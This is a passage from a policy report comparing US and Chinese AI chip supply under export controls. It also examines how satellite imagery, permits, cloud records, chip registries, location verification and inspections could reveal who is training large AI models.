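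| All American companies sell China 45% | 45% | 1.6 times | China leads by 1.1 times |

Smuggling has a large effect because China makes so few chips. If 4% of American output were smuggled in, China would gain about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its entire projected production. For the same reason, the 31-fold advantage is sensitive to the estimate of Chinese production, which is very uncertain. If Chinese production were twice as high as IFP assumes, the advantage would be about 15-fold.

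These ratios compare new chips, not total stocks. Even in the most extreme scenario, the United States would have about twice as much computing power as China at the end of 2026, because American companies started the year so far ahead. That scenario is also unlikely, since it requires companies like Google and Amazon, which mostly rent out their own chips, to sell them to China in large numbers.

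The government approved the H200 but not the B30A, which remains well above the 21,000 limit. The Substrate, an online publication, forecast that China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% would be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. IFP's projection for the United States is about 16 times as large as this forecast for China.

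The forecast now looks too high. Without any H200s, its estimate would fall to 128,000, which is below its interval. Some H200s have reached China, but the total is probably near the low end of the interval unless many more have arrived than officials and news reports suggest.

Converting these figures to H100-equivalents adds another uncertainty. IFP counts a B300 as about 3.8 H100s and Epoch AI counts it as 2.5, so 320,000 B300s could mean either 1.2 million or 800,000 H100-equivalents. The ratios probably differ because IFP uses TPP, which takes a chip's best result in any number format, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds.

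### Preserving the gap or keeping the market

Supporters of strict controls think computing power is the United States' main advantage over China in AI. IFP notes that China produces more science and engineering PhDs, generates far more electricity and has AI developers who can match American efficiency. A large lead in chips lets American companies train bigger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Selling chips to China could also leave fewer for American customers when factories are at full capacity.

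Opponents argue that controls give China a protected market in which to develop its own chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, says that Chinese chips seemed to spread faster as the controls tightened. Developers are optimising more models for those chips and have begun to train on them. If Chinese hardware and software become good enough to export, American companies could lose customers in other countries too. China alone provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began. Kessler defended the H200 decision partly on these grounds, saying in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

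The timing that Hugging Face describes doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth in Chinese chips. China already wanted to make its own chips before 2022, and AI companies everywhere were buying more hardware. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power in the past year, and attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports. But Huawei could have gained market share because Nvidia stopped exporting, without making more chips than it otherwise would have.

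Much of the disagreement is about whether too few customers or too few parts limit Huawei's production. If Huawei lacks customers, American sales could slow it down by taking orders away. If it lacks memory and working processors, it will sell everything it makes regardless, and American chips will add to China's total. For 2026, the evidence on memory and yields points to a shortage of parts, and Chinese technology companies complain that they can't get enough chips. IFP would therefore tighten controls on memory and chipmaking equipment instead of selling China more chips.

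The case for selling chips to China is stronger over a longer period, because export controls guarantee demand for Chinese chips, which encourages Chinese companies to invest in factories that take years to build. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could make up for its older manufacturing technology by expanding SMIC's capacity and packaging smaller dies together. If it could, today's gap would be a poor guide to the gap in 2030.

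American sales can slow this investment only if China allows its companies to buy the chips. Beijing banned purchases of the H20 in 2025 and required import licences for the H200 in 2026, which suggests that it will protect demand for Chinese chips even when American ones are available. These restrictions weaken the argument that sales would hold Huawei back, and mean that the small number of H200s in China can't be attributed to US controls alone.

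## Can counting chips and data centres show who is training large models?

Counting chips and data centres can show who is able to train a large model, but seldom who is training one. Outsiders have located a little under half of the world's AI computing power, and for most large sites they can estimate the number of chips and name the owner. But only the companies that run or rent the chips know what they are used for.

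### How many chips a large run needs

The chip-time method described earlier can also estimate how long a cluster would need for a training run. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Number of H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
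| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these training times. Because runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, a developer needs roughly 10,000 H100s to reach the California and New York threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and roughly 1,000 to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s with fast connections. A cluster just below that limit could have performed 10²⁶ operations in a month. A limit ten times lower, at 10¹⁹, would have covered nearly every cluster able to do so within nine months. Developers still had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government couldn't have used cluster reports to check most of what they declared.

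At first the limit covered almost nobody. The largest site in Epoch AI's records for August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 the next month. By mid-June 2026, more than 25 sites had passed that level, but they had only about ten owners, so reporting them would still have been a small burden.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and would take 50 years to reach the EU's threshold, so the limit is far stricter than enforcing current laws would require.

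But the treaty has much lower thresholds than those laws, because it is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore leaves a wide margin for enforcing the ban, but it can't enforce the approval rule.

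Some margin in the limit is useful because several small sites might train a model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could require inspectors to monitor even fairly small data centres. The limit would also become more restrictive as chips improve. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200s already counts as about 20 H100-equivalents, so a university that bought just one would have to put it in a monitored facility.

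### What outsiders can see

AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI buys satellite images, counts the cooling units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove. From this it estimates the site's IT power, which is the power available to its computing hardware. It then divides the IT power by the power needed to run one chip and its share of the server, which gives the number of chips. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying at the time.

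Permits are a second source of information. Data centres in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for their backup generators, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. At a Google site in Omaha, the cooling model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

The largest known site by computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, allowed a better test. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers there in August 2025 and estimated that they could cool about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. SpaceX, which now owns the site, later told investors that its first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s.

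Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows the site's growth by combining the same filing with later images. A second cluster of 110,000 chips was running by April 2026, and at least 220,000 more chips by June. With each chip equal to about 2.53 H100s, the total is

440,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2's IT power at 946 megawatts, and its separate calculations from the cooling equipment and gas turbines give about 850 and 900 megawatts. Its November 2026 dashboard implies a larger site, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The lower estimate of the site's size is probably more reliable because dated evidence supports each stage of construction. At that size, Colossus 2 would need about 18 days to repeat Grok 4's training at 30% utilisation, rather than the 13 days calculated earlier from the dashboard's figure.

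Power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI lists Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana as the largest by power, at 1,037 megawatts, but puts its computing capacity at only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which compute less per watt. Anyone who assumed that New Carlisle had the same chips as Colossus 2 would overestimate its computing capacity by about 50%.

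Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI once misidentified the type of cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Satellite images are especially useful for checking what companies say about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an April 2025 press release that said the steel structures of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates were complete. Images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was still going up in August.

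Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. At the power plant that serves Colossus 2, campaigners believed in April 2026 that there were 33 turbines, and the state regulator later confirmed 46. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Some of the increase may come from turbines that arrived between the counts.

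Once a site is finished, images show much less. The visible signs of activity may then be little more than the cars outside, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Power use isn't conclusive evidence of training either. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often a monitor relying on power use would mistake other work for AI training.

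### How much of the world's compute is on the map

Public tracking used to cover little, but it has improved quickly. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers an estimated 10–20% of total capacity as of March 2025. It includes 830,000 of the 2.5–4.5 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had made by late 2024. The survey puts this share at 20–37%, although these rounded numbers give 18–33%.

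Coverage depended on what each owner chose to publish. The survey found 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. It also found under 4% of Google's TPUs. Companies that sell or rent out chips like to advertise large installations. Others may prefer to hide their capacity from competitors, or announce only their biggest systems.

To test more directly whether it is possible to tell who is training what, the survey looked for the machine used in each of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. For about half, it found a system that the developer could plausibly have used, but it found official confirmation for only a third. The public already knew about these models, so the match rate would presumably be lower for undisclosed ones.

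Epoch AI's newer database of data centres has better coverage. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that it covered 13 sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing power at its launch in November 2025. A year later it covered 96 sites and an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how many chips are in operation worldwide.

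Some of the missing sites are large enough to matter. Epoch AI's cutoff is roughly 100 megawatts of IT power at full size, and lower outside the United States. At the 1,450 watts per H100 used earlier, 100 megawatts would run about 69,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in around six weeks.

### Why location doesn't reveal training

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator might want to verify: where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Evidence of chips' location is often little help in establishing the other two.

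Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 1 at 276,000 H100-equivalents, about the same as before Anthropic rented it, so a satellite image would not have shown that a different laboratory was now using the chips.

Colossus 2 has three users: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Any of them could be training models, running experiments or answering customers' questions, and the same chips can switch between these jobs. At 40% utilisation, the whole site could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three days, and a third of the chips could do so in about eight. Epoch AI had only five high-resolution images of the site by August 2026, so a training run of that size could easily begin and end between two of them.

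Scher and Thiergart suggest a method they call compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips do, and inspectors verify as many of the records as they can. The operator then shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The share of records that inspectors need to verify depends heavily on the threshold for a forbidden run.

A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 70 million chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for 68% of the total to rule one out. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses only 7 million, so they would have to account for 97%. A lower threshold therefore requires much more intrusive monitoring, even if inspectors know exactly how many chips the site has.

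### Which tools exist

Most of the tools that could connect chips to training runs are proposals. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Tool | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Exist; US cluster reporting ended when Trump revoked the 2023 order |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting the chips | Feasible; the 2023 order asked for a US rule on foreign customers |
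| Chip registry | Who is supposed to hold each chip | Proposed |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | In a US bill, not yet law |
| Data-centre inspections | Number and type of chips | One option in the same bill, and part of treaty proposals |
| Metering built into chips | Operations performed | Needs years of development |

Cloud companies already hold some of the best evidence. They record chip types, power use and network traffic as well as the chip-hours they bill for, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) separates three tasks: checking a customer's identity, classifying the customer's work and adding up the customer's compute. Adding up compute is the easiest to do without looking at anyone's code. A cloud company could rule out a 10²⁶ FLOP training run by any customer that used fewer than 14 million H100-hours, provided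 the customer didn't also rent chips elsewhere.

Classifying work is harder. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work. Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms can be false when training is rare. If 100 of a company's 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software was right 95% of the time for both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false.

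The 2023 US order instructed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers. The export rule of November 2026 has the narrower aim of limiting how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. It gives exporters and data centres a reason to ask who the customers are, but the government doesn't learn from it what those customers run.

A chip registry, which would record every transfer of an AI chip, would be manageable because AI chips are a small share of all chips. At present, US officials can lose track of a chip soon after it goes abroad. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* quotes Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as saying that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no reliable way to know where exported chips end up. A registry would show who should have each chip, but someone would still have to check that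 the chip was there.

**Location checks** could do part of this remotely. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Several servers can narrow the area, but not to a particular building. The method depends on the chip keeping its digital signing key secret.

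Estimates of how practical location verification is have become more cautious. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommended combining it with a registry. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It still favours using location checks to find leads and physical inspections to follow them up.

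The chip industry's American trade association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that the representatives never put this in writing.

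The bill, the Chip Security Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, reported on 9 December that the negotiated text of the annual defence bill includes the Act. Both chambers of Congress still had to hold final votes.

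The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The options include location checks, on-site audits, and certificates from American companies that control the chips.

**Inspections** need no new technology and can establish what kind of chips a building holds. Scher and Thiergart say this could begin immediately if governments let inspectors in to count chips and install cameras. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording does leave this choice to the Commerce Department.

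Even if it passes, the Act would do little to reveal who is training large models. It applies to chips abroad, while about 75% of the computing power counted in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* was in the United States. It also deals with where chips are, not what they are used for. Verifying use across borders would probably take hardware that doesn't exist yet. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

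### Privacy and control

Location checks reveal the least about a company's work. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters of the bill, quotes a passage saying that nobody may read the Act as requiring kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The passage does not ban companies from adding them, although CAIS Action Fund says the Act explicitly forbids kill switches.

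Buyers abroad may not trust the safeguards. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after American lawmakers proposed tracking them. Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access). If foreign customers saw American chips as tools of the US government, some would look for alternatives, and the government would no longer be able to track the computing power it wanted to monitor.

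CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the location servers, to avoid the conflict of interest chipmakers would have in policing their own customers. This would also create a central record of where exported AI chips are, which spies and thieves would want. Storing only approximate locations would reduce that risk but give investigators less information.

Checks on how chips are used raise more serious privacy problems because training code and data are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe some ways to limit what inspectors learn. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that rival governments both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Or they could limit the connections between small groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a large training run.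 This needs no access to code, but inspectors would have to be able to enter the site.

Control over computing power also gives political power, and the treaty proposal would concentrate a great deal of it. The United States and China would lead the treaty's executive council, and the agreement would restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could leak sensitive information and help authoritarian governments. They accept these risks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. People who think extinction is much less likely have little reason to accept them.

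Enforcing the laws now in force would require much less monitoring. A government could require cloud companies and owners of clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents to report chip-hours by customer, and ask about the work only when a customer's total was large enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Individuals, universities and most companies would never come near that threshold. The reports would still give the government a detailed view of competition among the leading laboratories, so the law would need to restrict who could see the reports and for what purpose.
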